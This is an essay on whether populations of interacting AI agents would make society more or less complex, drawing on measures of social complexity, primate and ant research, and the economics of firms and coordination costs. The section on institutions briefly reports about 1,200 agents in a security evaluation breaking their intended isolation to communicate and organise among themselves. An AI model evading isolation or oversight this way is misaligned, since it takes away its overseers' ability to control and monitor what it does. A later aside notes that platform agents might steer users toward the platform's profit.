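# Would Many Interacting Advanced AIs Make Society More Complex or Simpler?

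## What social complexity means and how it is measured

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on the world or send messages to others. Companies and individuals now give agents work that used to pass between people, such as writing software, comparing offers or negotiating a purchase. As the number of agents grows, they deal with each other more often, and the other agent in a negotiation may belong to a stranger or run the same model. Human societies that grew large and busy developed laws, offices, professions and courts. Whether a society full of capable AI agents would develop more of these institutions or need fewer is an open question with three main answers.

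Complexity may rise because more agents mean more dealings, more specialists and more disputes, and each new arrangement gives other agents something else to respond to. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect the spread of advanced agents to produce "multi-agent systems of unprecedented complexity".

Social complexity may instead fall. People need contracts, guarantors and courts partly because they cannot see each other's intentions or rely on each other's promises. Agents that could bargain quickly and trust the resulting agreements might need only a few simple ways of coordinating. Wei Dai's 2019 essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* mentions an extreme case, in which AIs merge their utility functions (mathematical descriptions of their goals) and then pursue a single goal.

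Or complexity may move from one place to another. Thousands of contracts between firms could disappear because one large agent, or one company staffed by copies of a model, now does the same work internally. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how lower coordination costs could shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Complexity could also move out of firms. According to *The Headless Firm* (2026), cheaper market transactions may shrink firms and shift coordination from management to shared technical protocols.

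### Agents, institutions and conventions

An agent population is many AI agents that interact repeatedly, whether they are copies of one model or different models with different owners. Its members can be hard to count. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The three programs do different jobs, but none has an aim of its own, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. They reserve "society" for a large population whose members have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions and keep interacting over time, and in their view no existing system meets all of these conditions. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) similarly argues that group patterns among agents are worth studying but do not yet justify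 concluding that AI systems have a society. Roles, ties and rules can still be counted in a population that does not meet that standard.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles or procedures that shapes how members of a group deal with one another. *Institutions*, by the economic historian Douglass North (1991), calls them "humanly devised constraints" and includes informal ones, such as taboos and codes of conduct, alongside constitutions and property rights. To cover AI agents, the definition must drop the word "humanly", because agents can develop rules that nobody wrote for them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an example from July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI security evaluation, but they found a way to communicate and developed conventions and a division of labour.

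A convention is a shared way of doing something that works because everyone else does it too. Americans drive on the right, but the left would work just as well if they all switched. Everybody also eats and sleeps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that such regularities are not conventions. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis modelled the driving case as a game, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates. Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Once both have settled on A, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Conventions can therefore keep order without enforcement, but only where interests coincide. A driver gains nothing by taking the wrong side of the road, but a seller may gain a good deal by shipping bad goods, and a convention alone gives the buyer little protection against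 that.

### Three kinds of complexity

Organisational complexity is how many distinct roles a group has and how finely its labour is divided. A restaurant kitchen with a sauce cook, a pastry cook and a dishwasher has more of it than a household where everybody cooks.

Relational complexity is how varied and changeable the ties between a group's members are, including rivalries, ranks and alliances. Thirty pupils in a classroom all have the same role, but a new teacher can take months to work out the friendships and feuds among them.

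Institutional complexity is how many rules, layers of authority and specialised bodies a society has. Buying a house, for example, involves a land registry, a mortgage lender and a tax office, all backed by courts.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. In *Social complexity and kinship in animal societies*, Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2018) distinguished organisational from relational complexity in mammals and found that species with a great deal of one seldom have much of the other. In the bazaar economies that North describes, both are high but institutional complexity is low. Exchange may employ 40 to 50 per cent of a town's workers, with a very fine division of labour, and traders haggle over every term and work constantly to turn strangers into regular partners. Yet no organisation publishes prices, weights and measures are only partly standardised, and the government hardly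 intervenes. A claim that "complexity" will rise or fall among AI agents therefore means little unless it specifies which kind.

### One scale or several

Anthropologists have long tried to place whole societies on one scale. An influential 1962 scheme sorted them into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states, but critics objected that it forced enormous diversity into four categories. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes a simpler measure, still widely used, that counts the levels of authority above the local community. A society whose villages answer to district chiefs, who answer to a king, scores two. The measure comes from a catalogue that now covers 1,264 societies. It is a limited measure of institutional complexity because it counts only levels of authority.

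The most ambitious attempt, *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018), uses Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. The team divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each, one where centralised states had appeared early, one where they had appeared late, and one in between. For each of the 30 places, they listed the societies that had occupied it at hundred-year intervals, starting as early as 9600 BCE in some places and ending as late as 1900 CE in others, which gave 414 societies. They coded 51 variables for these societies and grouped the variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, specialised government posts, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of texts, and money.

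They then looked for principal components. A principal component is a single score that adds up many measurements, each with its own weight. Suppose a tailor records height, arm length, leg length and shoe size for a thousand customers. Tall people tend to have long arms and big feet, so one number for body size captures most of the information in the four measurements. The first principal component uses the weights that make this number vary as much as possible from one customer to the next. The more closely the measurements move together, the larger the share of the total variation it captures. With nine unrelated characteristics on a common scale, that share would be only about 11 per cent.

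The first component in the Seshat data captured 77.2 per cent of the variation. Turchin and colleagues had expected two components, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else, but all nine characteristics contributed about equally to a single component. The correlations between pairs of characteristics ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. As a check, the team set aside each world region in turn, fitted a model to the others and used it to predict each characteristic of the societies in the missing region from their other characteristics. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had only eight societies to predict. About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the databank were missing, and the team filled the gaps with several sets of plausible values.

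The regularity looks real, but it is narrower than the phrase "social complexity" suggests. Three of the nine characteristics measure size, and the team interpreted the component as a composite of the roles, institutions and technologies that let large numbers of people act as one political unit. They note that it misses other forms of complexity, such as the intricate marriage rules of the Aranda of Australia and the sophisticated norms Turkana herders use to assemble large raiding parties. Neither people would score high on characteristics such as bureaucrats or coinage. Societies also may not be spread evenly along the scale. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) reanalysed 271 past societies from a version of the same data and found two clearly separate clusters, with five smaller ones inside them.

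Biologists who compare animal societies have mostly reached the opposite view. Some call a society complex because it is large, others because its members have specialised roles, and others because each relationship in it is different. Kappeler, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2019), in *Social complexity*, point out that such measures need not agree and that two common ones are negatively correlated across mammals. They leave open whether a single scale is possible or even useful. Prox and Farine (2019), in *A framework for conceptualizing dimensions of social organization in mammals*, scored 208 species on eight dimensions, including group size, sex ratio, tolerance of other groups and the number of nested levels, and found that the dimensions were largely independent.

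The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because each result depends partly on which variables the researchers chose. Prox and Farine set out to find dimensions that were largely independent of each other, so their aim partly determined their finding. Turchin and colleagues chose features that historians associate with large states, and large states tend to have them together. The primatologist Peter Kappeler (2019) writes in *A framework for studying social complexity* that no comprehensive index exists for animals, but he takes the Seshat result as a sign that similar methods could produce one.

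The single scale is a poor guide for AI agents, at least for now. The Seshat component works because size, hierarchy, officials and writing rose together among humans, who forget things and can keep track of only so many other people. These traits may not rise together among AI agents. A million copies of one model might score like an empire on population but like a hamlet on levels of hierarchy, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference. It is safer to report each quantity separately until someone has measured whether they also rise together in agent populations.

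### A hundred agents and one hub

How complex a society appears can depend on whether one counts its agents or the relationships between them. If any of 100 agents may deal with any other, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible relationships, where dividing by 2 avoids counting each pair twice. If the same 100 agents deal only through a central hub, such as a trading platform, there are 100 relationships, one between each agent and the hub.

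The gap between possible relationships and hub links widens as the population grows. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents have 499,500 possible relationships but only 1,000 links to a hub. The number of pairs grows quadratically, not exponentially as Kappeler says, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of possible alliances grows even faster, and 100 agents can form 161,700 groups of three.

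By this count the hub makes the population about fifty times simpler. But 4,950 is the maximum number of ties, and most of those pairs may never deal with each other. Even a large number of ties can involve very little relational complexity, because the pairs that do interact may all follow the same convention. A single sentence would then describe every relationship, much as one traffic rule covers every pair of drivers who meet on a road.

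The hub needs its own rules for who may join, whose request comes first, and what happens when two members give different accounts of the same deal. Somebody also has to watch the hub, since every member depends on it. Törnberg considers a comparable case, scientific publishing by AI agents, in which editors decide what enters the record. Editors can be biased or favour particular owners, so he proposes recording their decisions with reasons, tying their authority to past performance, and allowing independent appeals. He also wants separate procedures for judging whether a finding is sound and for deciding how much attention it deserves. These safeguards need further checks, because performance scores may reward conformity and an appeals body may share the bias it is meant to correct.

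The hub removes relational complexity and adds institutional complexity, and there is no common unit for comparing a bilateral relationship with an appeals procedure. How much the hub simplifies depends largely on whether its rulebook grows with its membership. If the rules that serve 100 agents also serve 100,000, the hub simplifies more as membership grows, but the saving shrinks if new members keep bringing new kinds of dispute. Human history suggests the second case, since larger societies in the Seshat data also had more levels of hierarchy and more specialised officials. AIs may not follow that pattern, because human officials tire and can read only so many files in a day.

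The count also depends on where one agent ends and the next begins. If the 100 agents are copies under one owner, an observer might reasonably treat them as a single agent with no internal relationships. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that it may be useful to think of a cooperating group of AIs as one AI, and *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that a company of copies would look from the outside "like a unified intelligence". Redrawing the boundary this way removes 4,950 possible relationships from the count, but the messages between the copies stay the same. One principled way to set the boundary is to check whether each part can pursue its own objective, as Lee and colleagues do for the coding system. Even so, anyone who claims that a merger of agents has made society simpler should say what happens inside the merged agent.

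### Complexity and legibility

A system's complexity is separate from its legibility, which is how far an outsider with limited time can understand, predict and trace what the system does. A national railway has thousands of trains and a thick rulebook, yet a traveller with a timetable can usually tell where the 8:15 will be at nine o'clock. A flock of starlings is harder to predict, even if each bird's actions are simple. Kappeler notes that in collective behaviour generally, simple actions by individuals can produce complex patterns in the group.

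Legibility also depends on who is looking. Kappeler and colleagues describe a proposal to study animal societies through the complexity their members experience, as well as from outside. These two views could differ greatly for AI agents, because a program might read ten thousand contracts in the time a human auditor needs for one. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) already lists legibility as a separate principle for managing the risks of agents, alongside auditability and human oversight. A simple society can still be illegible, for example if it settled every dispute by one short rule written in a notation that only the agents could read. Ten thousand contracts in plain English would be complex, but with a good index a patient lawyer could still find the relevant clause.

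## Evidence from animal societies: brains, group size and kinship

Animal species differ widely in brain size and in how their members live together, so comparing them is a rough test of whether cleverer individuals build more complex societies. Biologists and psychologists have argued over the answer for half a century. They began with monkeys and apes, but some of the most useful evidence now comes from mole-rats and ants.

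### The social brain hypothesis

Primates have unusually large brains, and brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so the extra tissue presumably provides a benefit that justifies the energy. According to the social brain hypothesis, the benefit is that it helps primates manage relationships. A monkey in a stable group has to find enough food while staying with the others, and it has to cope with the quarrels that break out when many animals feed in the same place. Knowing who won the last fight and who is likely to join the next one helps it do this. Larger groups contain more relationships to follow, so species that live in them should need bigger brains.

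The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar published the main evidence in 1992. He divided the volume of each primate's neocortex, a part of the brain involved in memory and learning, by the volume of the rest of the brain. Primates with higher ratios lived in larger groups on average. The human ratio is about four, and Dunbar extended the trend to that ratio to predict a human group size of about 150. This figure, now called Dunbar's number, is an estimate of how many stable relationships one person typically maintains.

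Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, cites 23 studies of personal networks and communities, from many cultures and periods, that support a size of about 150 people, though individuals vary a good deal. He describes this group as one of a series of nested circles of 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 people, each about three times the size of the one inside it. He attributes the circles to a trade-off, since relationships take time to maintain and some bring more benefit for that time than others.

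A limit of this kind would help explain why large human societies have so many institutions. People in a small village can rely on knowing each other, but city residents deal with strangers every day and need other reasons to trust them.

### A contest in social cunning

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had already proposed a more competitive version of the idea in *The social function of intellect* (1976). He was puzzled that apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, yet the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. They had plenty of food and few predators. He concluded that the hard problems in an ape's life are other apes. In Humphrey's reading, Robinson Crusoe could survive on his island through practical skill, and his life became difficult when Man Friday arrived.

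Members of a group gain from holding it together, but each can also gain by outmanoeuvring the rest. The others react, so an animal has to plan several moves ahead, as a chess player does. Humphrey thought this would set off an evolutionary "ratchet". If animals with more social skill leave more offspring, skill spreads through the population. The next generation then faces cleverer rivals, and an animal that would once have won most contests is now average. He expected the process to stop when social life took up so much time that animals had too little left for finding food.

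The simulations in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* produced this kind of arms race. Simulated players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit it. As some strategies became more complex, selection favoured others that could outwit them. More memory allowed a player to recognise a partner that never cooperated and adjust its play, but it also made false cooperators possible. The players had only one kind of social decision to make, so the simulations show that such a race can happen, but not how often it happens in nature.

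Humphrey's argument matters here because a group can become harder to live in simply because its relationships grow more complex, even if it gains no members, roles or rules. But its members also need a reason to stay. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz object that if group life mainly meant being exploited by companions, no animal would choose a close-knit group, since a loose herd would offer just as many chances to exploit others.

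### Disputes over diet and the number 150

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested the hypothesis on a much larger sample of primates than earlier studies. They allowed for body size and common descent, since closely related species often resemble each other just because they share ancestors. Fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also supplies more energy for a large brain.

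Earlier support for the social brain hypothesis was less consistent than it looked. DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* describes two studies, one of which found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other in species where several males and females mate within the same group. Both teams were able to interpret their result as support for the hypothesis because nobody had settled which mating system counted as more complex.

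In *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, Dunbar replies that DeCasien and colleagues asked what limits brain size, whereas the social brain hypothesis concerns what limits group size. He considers diet an obvious limit on brain size because a large brain needs a lot of food. He argues that the need to live in larger groups favoured larger brains, which then required a better diet. He recommends path analysis, which compares possible chains of cause and effect among several variables, and reports that four such analyses support this order of events. However, path analysis relies on correlations among living species, so researchers using it cannot observe which change came first.

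Dunbar also counts more than 50 published analyses, all but five of which found that brain size predicts group size. This tally is less impressive than it seems, because most of the replications that Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) reviewed in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* used the same brain measurements.

To test Dunbar's estimate of 150 for human group size, one team repeated his extrapolation from other primates with newer data on as many as 142 species and two families of statistical methods. One family gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, and the other gave averages between 16 and 42. The analysis closest to Dunbar's original idea gave an estimate of 69, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 292. Across all the main analyses the intervals ran from 2 to 520, and the team concluded that "specifying any one number is futile".

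Dunbar answers that primates fall into several groups, each with its own line on the graph, and that a single line through all of them is too flat. The effect is easy to see in his equations. For all primates together he gives

log₁₀(group size) = 0.42 + 2.44 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio),

and the human ratio of about 4.1 then yields a group of 82. For apes and humans alone he gives

log₁₀(group size) = −0.95 + 5.11 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio),

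which yields 152, with an interval from 100 to 228.

The steeper line is weak evidence because Dunbar included humans among the points he used to draw it, which partly accounts for its agreement with the human figure. His equation for apes alone gives about 140, but his graph has only four ape points: gibbons, gorillas, orangutans, and chimpanzees and bonobos combined.

Dunbar also argues that the intervals are too wide, and that Lindenfors and colleagues should have given the range for the average instead of the range for single observations. But the wider range is the right one, because each point on the graph is already the average group size of one kind of primate, and the aim is to predict one more such point, for humans. For Dunbar's own line through all primates, the wider range is about 26 to 246.

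The figure of 150 may still describe people reasonably well, since some counts of actual contacts also support it, although Lindenfors and colleagues cite other counts that differ widely. The weak step is deriving it from brain size. The primate data don't establish 150 as a ceiling, and people have cultural ways of cooperating in much larger groups.

Group size may also be a poor measure of how demanding social life is. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the mixed evidence and argues that the demands depend largely on whether animals' interests conflict. A bird can respond to an alarm call without knowing the caller, because the warning is useful whoever gives it. Among rivals, however, it can matter who the other animal is. In one species of paper wasp, several queens share a nest and compete, and they can recognise each other's faces.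 Queens of a closely related species nest alone and have not evolved this ability.

The same contrast appears in birds. Australian magpies that grow up in larger groups do better on cognitive tests, and their groups contain several breeding females with conflicting interests. Pied babblers show no link between group size and test performance. They live among relatives, only the dominant birds breed, and they have little to negotiate.

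### Close relatives and strangers

Lukas and Clutton-Brock examined this question across mammals. They looked for every social species in which geneticists had measured kinship among all the adult females of a group, and found up to 42, depending on the behaviour studied. Kinship is about 0.5 for a mother and daughter or for full sisters, 0.25 for half-sisters and zero for unrelated animals. The average within a group usually falls between 0.25 and 0.5 in social mole-rats and some mongooses, but seldom exceeds 0.05 in chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas. Even in species whose females stay in the group they were born in, average kinship can be low if several females breed and the breeding males are soon replaced. The researchers collected published reports of how the females behaved and allowed for shared ancestry among the species.

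| Behaviour among females | Species compared | More common where females are |
|---|---|---|
| Females feed young that are not their own | 41 | Close kin |
| Females kill other females' young | 31 | Close kin |
| Subordinate females do not breed | 42 | Close kin |
| Breeders and helpers do different work | 42 | Close kin |
| Frequent aggression | 22 | Mostly unrelated |
| A clear ranking of all females | 42 | Mostly unrelated |
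| Coalitions in fights | 42 | Mostly unrelated |
| Evenly returned grooming | 13 | Mostly unrelated |

Kinship predicted the rate of aggression better than the number of adult females did, so larger groups were not necessarily more aggressive. Making up after fights and consoling the loser seem to occur only where kinship is low, but Lukas and Clutton-Brock had too little data to test this.

Close kinship does not guarantee peace or a wide range of roles. The killing of other females' young was more common among relatives, although the evidence for this was the weakest of the four traits linked to close kinship, and its 95 per cent interval included zero. These mammals divide labour mainly between females that breed and females that help, so a meerkat group has few roles.

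Among 36 species with suitable measurements, those with ranks, coalitions and other signs of relational complexity tended to have larger brains, while those living among close kin tended to have smaller ones. Both patterns remained after Lukas and Clutton-Brock allowed for body size, diet and life in trees, and both appeared when they measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain. This gives some support to the social brain hypothesis if social complexity is judged by rivalry and alliance rather than group size. The evidence is only correlational, however, and Lukas and Clutton-Brock caution that brain size is an unreliable guide to mental ability.

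They explain the split between the two kinds of society by conflicts of interest. The underlying theory comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A gene for helping relatives can spread when

r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. A female who gives up one offspring to help a full sister, with r = 0.5, gains only if the sister raises more than two extra. Between clones r = 1, so any net gain is enough. Unrelated animals have no such reason to help, and it matters much more to them whether a partner returned the last favour. In species with low kinship, females commonly direct their help at the few relatives they have. Where nearly everyone is a close relative, they show little sign of favouring the closest.

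A shared stake in the group may matter more than shared genes. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* (García-Ruiz and Rubenstein, 2026) simulated 5,000 territories, each with one breeder and a changing number of helpers. A helper could defend the young, at some risk to its life, or do work such as feeding them, which reduced its chances of becoming a breeder later. In one version, larger groups gave their members no survival advantage, so kinship was the only reason to help. Another version swapped newborns between groups, which removed kinship but kept the survival advantage.

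In the simulation, kinship alone seldom produced division of labour, because most subordinates left to try to breed elsewhere. The survival advantage alone produced it, and combining the two made it more stable. The result depends partly on the model's built-in assumption that breeders do best when they receive similar amounts of both kinds of help. Still, it shows that unrelated individuals can specialise if each does better when the group thrives.

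Humans divide labour more finely than any other mammal, even though their ancestors probably lived in groups with low average kinship, as African apes do. Lukas and Clutton-Brock conclude that human division of labour probably evolved by a different route from that of mole-rats and meerkats.

### Colonies of near-identical ants

Insect colonies combine very close kinship with very small brains, and they show that a complex society does not need complex members. In a 2001 review of ant colonies, Carl Anderson and Daniel McShea argued that individual workers tend to be simpler in species whose colonies are more complex. A worker that does only part of a job can manage with a smaller range of behaviour. Comparisons of brains loosely fit this pattern. Insects that live in colonies with sterile workers often have smaller brains than related insects that do not cooperate, and the same is true of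 some birds that raise young together.

Division of labour may not require members that differ in genes or age. The clonal raider ant has no queens, and its workers reproduce without mating, in synchronised batches, so all the adults in a colony can have almost the same genes and the same age. Ulrich and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour*, made colonies of 1 to 16 of these ants, marked each ant with paint and tracked them using webcams and software. Division of labour appeared in groups as small as six. In larger groups, ants became more specialised and differed more from each other. Larger groups also kept nest conditions more stable and produced more offspring per ant.

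The usual explanation for division of labor is that workers have slightly different thresholds for starting a task. Suppose four flatmates each have a different tolerance for dirty dishes. The least tolerant one always washes up before the pile bothers the others, so even a small difference in tolerance can leave one person doing all the dishes, although nobody assigned the job. According to Ulrich, in *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*, the team at first thought that the ants must be influencing each other directly, but a standard threshold model reproduced the results without this. A later study, *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, mixed clonal ants of different ages, genes and body types and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

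Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, tested a single task under tighter control. They set up 36 colonies of four or eight ants, all 77 days old. Three times, an hour apart, they placed a dead ant of another species in the nest and recorded which workers tried to sting it. One ant met the intruder 14 times in a trial and never stung, while another tried to sting in 13 of 18 encounters. Individuals were moderately consistent in their aggression across trials. The correlation between the ants' aggression rankings in the second and third trials was 0.41 in colonies of four and 0.46 in colonies of eight. Individuals also differed more from one another in the larger colonies.

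In *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, the ecologist Deborah Gordon (2015) argues that "division of labour" is the wrong name for what most ants do, because it implies lasting specialists who improve through practice, like Adam Smith's shoemakers and candle-makers. Ants change jobs as the colony's needs change. In about 276 of the 326 ant genera, the workers are all of similar size, so few workers have bodies built for one task. Gordon prefers "task allocation", which covers all the processes that lead an ant to be foraging at a given moment, including its recent encounters with other ants. Such a system copes well with losses because another worker can take over an unfinished job, whereas a restaurant's janitor usually can't replace a missing chef.

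Other experiments support part of Gordon's case. In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, Dornhaus (2008) measured how quickly workers of one species did four tasks, such as collecting honey and carrying young to a new nest. Ants that specialised in a task were no faster at it. *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* also reports no gain in efficiency from specialising, but the inflexibility it found counts against Gordon's picture of interchangeable workers. The clonal ants fall somewhere between the two views. Li and colleagues found consistent differences among them over a few hours, which meets their definition of specialisation but is far short of specialising for life.

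### From animals to AI agents

None of these experiments involved AI, so any lesson for agents is an inference. The simplest inference treats copies of one model as very close kin. A company staffed by copies might then resemble an ant colony, with many roles and little rivalry. Agents with different owners would be more like unrelated apes. They might compete for customers, rank each other by reputation and form alliances that last until a better partner turns up. A large economy with both could have high organisational complexity within each group of copies and growing relational complexity between the groups. Animals offer much less guidance about institutional complexity, because they have no courts or written rules.

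The comparison with animal societies fails where it relies on kin selection. Relatives help each other because natural selection has favoured genes that spread through relatives' offspring, but an AI agent's goals come from its training and instructions. If one copy of a model bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, being identical does not give them a common interest in the price. A shared goal is a closer counterpart to kinship, and agents that share a goal will often share an owner. García-Ruiz and Rubenstein's simulation is consistent with this, because a common stake produced specialists without any kinship. Being copies of the same model could still matter for agents with different owners if it helped them predict each other or reach a deliberate agreement.

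The ant experiments apply more easily to AIs, because small differences can produce specialists without anyone planning them. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* describes a model without evolution, in which individuals forage when hungry and share what they find, and some end up foraging more than others. Copies of an AI could come to specialize in a similar way. An agent that happens to repair a payment system gathers notes about it, which makes it the natural choice for the next repair.

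Such roles might not last, and Gordon's objection applies even more strongly to AI copies than to ants. A person needs years to become an electrician, but a copy can receive new instructions in a moment and read the previous agent's notes. An observer might count fifty roles among a thousand copies at noon and find every agent in a different role by evening. Roles would probably last longer where agents had different tools or permissions, or where the work itself changed little. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* describes simulations that offer some support for this, in which specialists emerged in unchanging environments when individuals had little conflict with their group.

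External memory weakens the comparison with primates. An agent can keep a searchable record of every dealing with ten thousand partners, so a limit set by the size of a monkey's brain would not automatically apply to it, although researchers have measured a different kind of group-size limit in language models. These records could make society more complex if agents used them to maintain far more distinct relationships than any person could. They could also make it simpler if agents shared them, because a newcomer could then check a stranger's history and treat all partners with good histories alike. Similarly, bottlenose dolphins and orcas use signature whistles or group dialects to guide cooperation in larger groups, so they do not have to remember every past encounter.

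Humphrey thought that social life, like chess, could not be played from accumulated knowledge alone, and records would not change that. An agent may know from records that a partner kept its last hundred promises and still not know what it will do when the stakes are a thousand times higher. Humphrey's ratchet might turn faster among agents, because genes take generations to spread, whereas developers can release a better negotiator within months and an agent can change tactics in the middle of a deal. He expected the time spent on arguments to slow the ratchet, but that limit would be weaker for programs, which can settle in seconds an argument that would take people a week. The ratchet also depends on rivalry, so ten agents working for ten competing owners could develop more intricate relationships than a million copies working for one.

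## Cheaper coordination: economic theory and the historical record

Evidence about institutions has to come from human economies, because animals offer little guidance on them. Economists study institutions partly through coordination costs, which are the time and resources people spend finding partners, negotiating agreements and checking that they are kept. AI agents could do much of this work for far less than people charge. Society might then spend less on coordination, or people and agents might make so many new deals that total spending rises.

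### Why firms exist

In the economic theory of the 1930s, prices directed production. If bricklayers earned more in one town than in another, some of them moved there. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that managers direct much of production instead. A factory worker who changes departments, for example, usually does so because a manager ordered it. This is odd if prices can organise production.

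Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts avoid some of this work, but they are hard to write when buyers do not yet know what they will need. Under an employment contract, the employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, so the employer can decide the details later. A restaurant owner who employs a cook, for example, does not have to negotiate over each dish.

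Managing people also has costs. As a firm grows, each further task may become more expensive to organise, and the manager may make more mistakes about where people and machines are most useful. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise. Coase expected management to be harder when a firm's work is spread over many places, its tasks differ widely and prices are likely to change.

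A new technology's effect on the size of firms depends on which of the two costs it lowers more. Coase used the telephone as an example. It helps a manager supervise a distant branch, which favours larger firms, but it also helps a buyer call several suppliers, which favours smaller ones. AI agents also lower both costs. An agent that compares suppliers and drafts contracts makes buying cheaper, while one that assigns work and checks reports makes managing cheaper.

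Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, express this choice as a formula for a company that regularly needs the same kind of legal work. F is the yearly cost of maintaining an in-house team, c is the extra cost of each job the team does, and p is the price an outside firm charges per job. If p is higher than c, doing the work in-house pays once the number of jobs a year reaches

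q* = F / (p − c).

Suppose an in-house legal team costs $200,000 a year plus $100 for each contract it reviews, and an outside firm charges $500 per contract. The team is cheaper above a threshold of 500 contracts a year, so a company with 600 should have its own. Suppose AI then halves both in-house costs. If the outside price stays at $500, the threshold falls to about 222, and many smaller companies should also hire their own lawyers. But if outside firms use the same AI and cut their price to $150, the threshold rises to 1,000, and the company with 600 contracts should close its team.

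Among American lawyers in private employment, the share working outside the legal-services industry has changed little so far, from 28.7 per cent in 2019 to 29.0 per cent in 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may not yet be reliable enough to change this. In an October 2026 test, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of long legal tasks. The three researchers work for micro1, which makes tests of legal AI, but the employment figures come from a US government survey.

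### Savings and new frictions

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is the best-known economic forecast for AI agents, and it concentrates on markets. It observes that agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. People tire of comparing flats after a few evenings, but an agent could negotiate with many landlords at once, and could start in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027. Agents would also make some projects worthwhile that nobody would have attempted before, because the search alone would have cost more than the result was worth.

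Some of these savings could make markets simpler. Since 1962, economists have known of a procedure called deferred acceptance that matches two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Each participant has to rank many possible partners, which few people have the patience to do. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could produce the rankings from a description of what the person wants. One procedure would then replace thousands of separate applications and interviews.

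They also expect new frictions, starting with congestion. A job applicant who can use an agent to write tailored cover letters with almost no effort has a strong incentive to apply everywhere. If all applicants do this, employers have to spend more time sorting through applications and may find it harder to pick the right person.

Prices may also become harder to compare. Large differences remained between online sellers' prices for the same product, even though many economists had expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues think that sellers facing skilled shopping agents may find more elaborate ways to obscure their prices. Sellers may also set a separate price for each customer, and the customer's agent may respond by withholding information. This would resemble the contest that Humphrey described among apes.

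The likely remedies for these problems are mostly new rules and services. Platforms may charge for each post or message to discourage floods of them. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets website owners charge AI programs for collecting their pages. Markets may also need ways to prove that an account belongs to a real person, along with verified credentials and reputation records. So cheap messages could make institutions more complex even while they make each deal cheaper. Platforms may also keep some of the savings by supplying their own agents, which could steer users towards whatever earns the platform the most.

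*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the main remaining cost of coordination among agents is often passing on context. One agent has to hand over what it knows about a task, the next has to interpret it, and somebody has to check that nothing important was lost. An agent planning a holiday might pass the hotel booking to another agent and leave out that one of the travellers uses a wheelchair. A better contract would not have prevented this, because neither agent cheated.

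Checking is also the weak point in the argument that firms will shrink. Klein and Wieczorek, who wrote *The Headless Firm* and founded a company in this field, divide coordination cost into connecting suppliers to each other, verifying their work and governing the system. A shared protocol reduces the number of connections needed, as a central hub does. Their forecast holds only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers who work on it. With good reusable tests, a job split among 16 suppliers might cost only four times as much to check as a job done by one. If every pair of contributions needed its own check, the same job would require 120 checks, and giving it all to one large firm might be cheaper.

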